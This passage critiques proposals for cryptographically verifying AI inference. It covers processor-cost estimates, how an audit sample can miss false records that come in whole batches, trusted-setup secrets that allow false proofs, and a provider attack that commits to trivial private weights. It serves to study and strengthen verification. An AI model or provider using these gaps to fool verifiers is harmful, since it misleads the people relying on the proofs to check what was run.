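Cankaya bases his estimate on operation counts for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The estimate is three processors, and he expects emulation to multiply that by at least ten. His largest case, 32,000 sequences of 100,000 tokens, requires 275 processors, but that figure seems to assume they run at full speed. At 60% of full speed, which he assumes for the smaller case, it would require about 460, or at least 4,600 with emulation, well above the "tens to hundreds" in his summary.

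The estimate also depends on how the verifier chooses its sample. If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 independent checks find at least one with 96% probability. But Cankaya's example takes 50 batches of 64 sequences. If false records come in whole batches, as they would if the recorded batch size were false, the sample gives only 50 independent checks, and the probability falls to about 5%. Taking each sequence from a different batch would restore the 96%. This should need little extra computation, because the content of the neighboring sequences does not affect the result.

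The verifier can check the proofs without having the weights, but must trust other things. The prototype behind *Seal, Then Sample* generates its setup parameters locally. Whoever generates them may learn a secret that makes false proofs possible, so a real service would need parameters from a trusted source. Sable's setup has no such secret, but someone other than the provider must publish the weight commitment and a fingerprint of the lookup tables and other constants. If the provider supplied the fingerprint, it could choose the tables.

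Closed models remain the hardest case. Outsiders cannot replay inference without the weights. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them all. FlashProve hides the weights, but outsiders then cannot compare the integer model with the original. A correct proof also does not rule out an attack cited in *Seal, Then Sample*, in which the provider commits to private weights that require only trivial computation.
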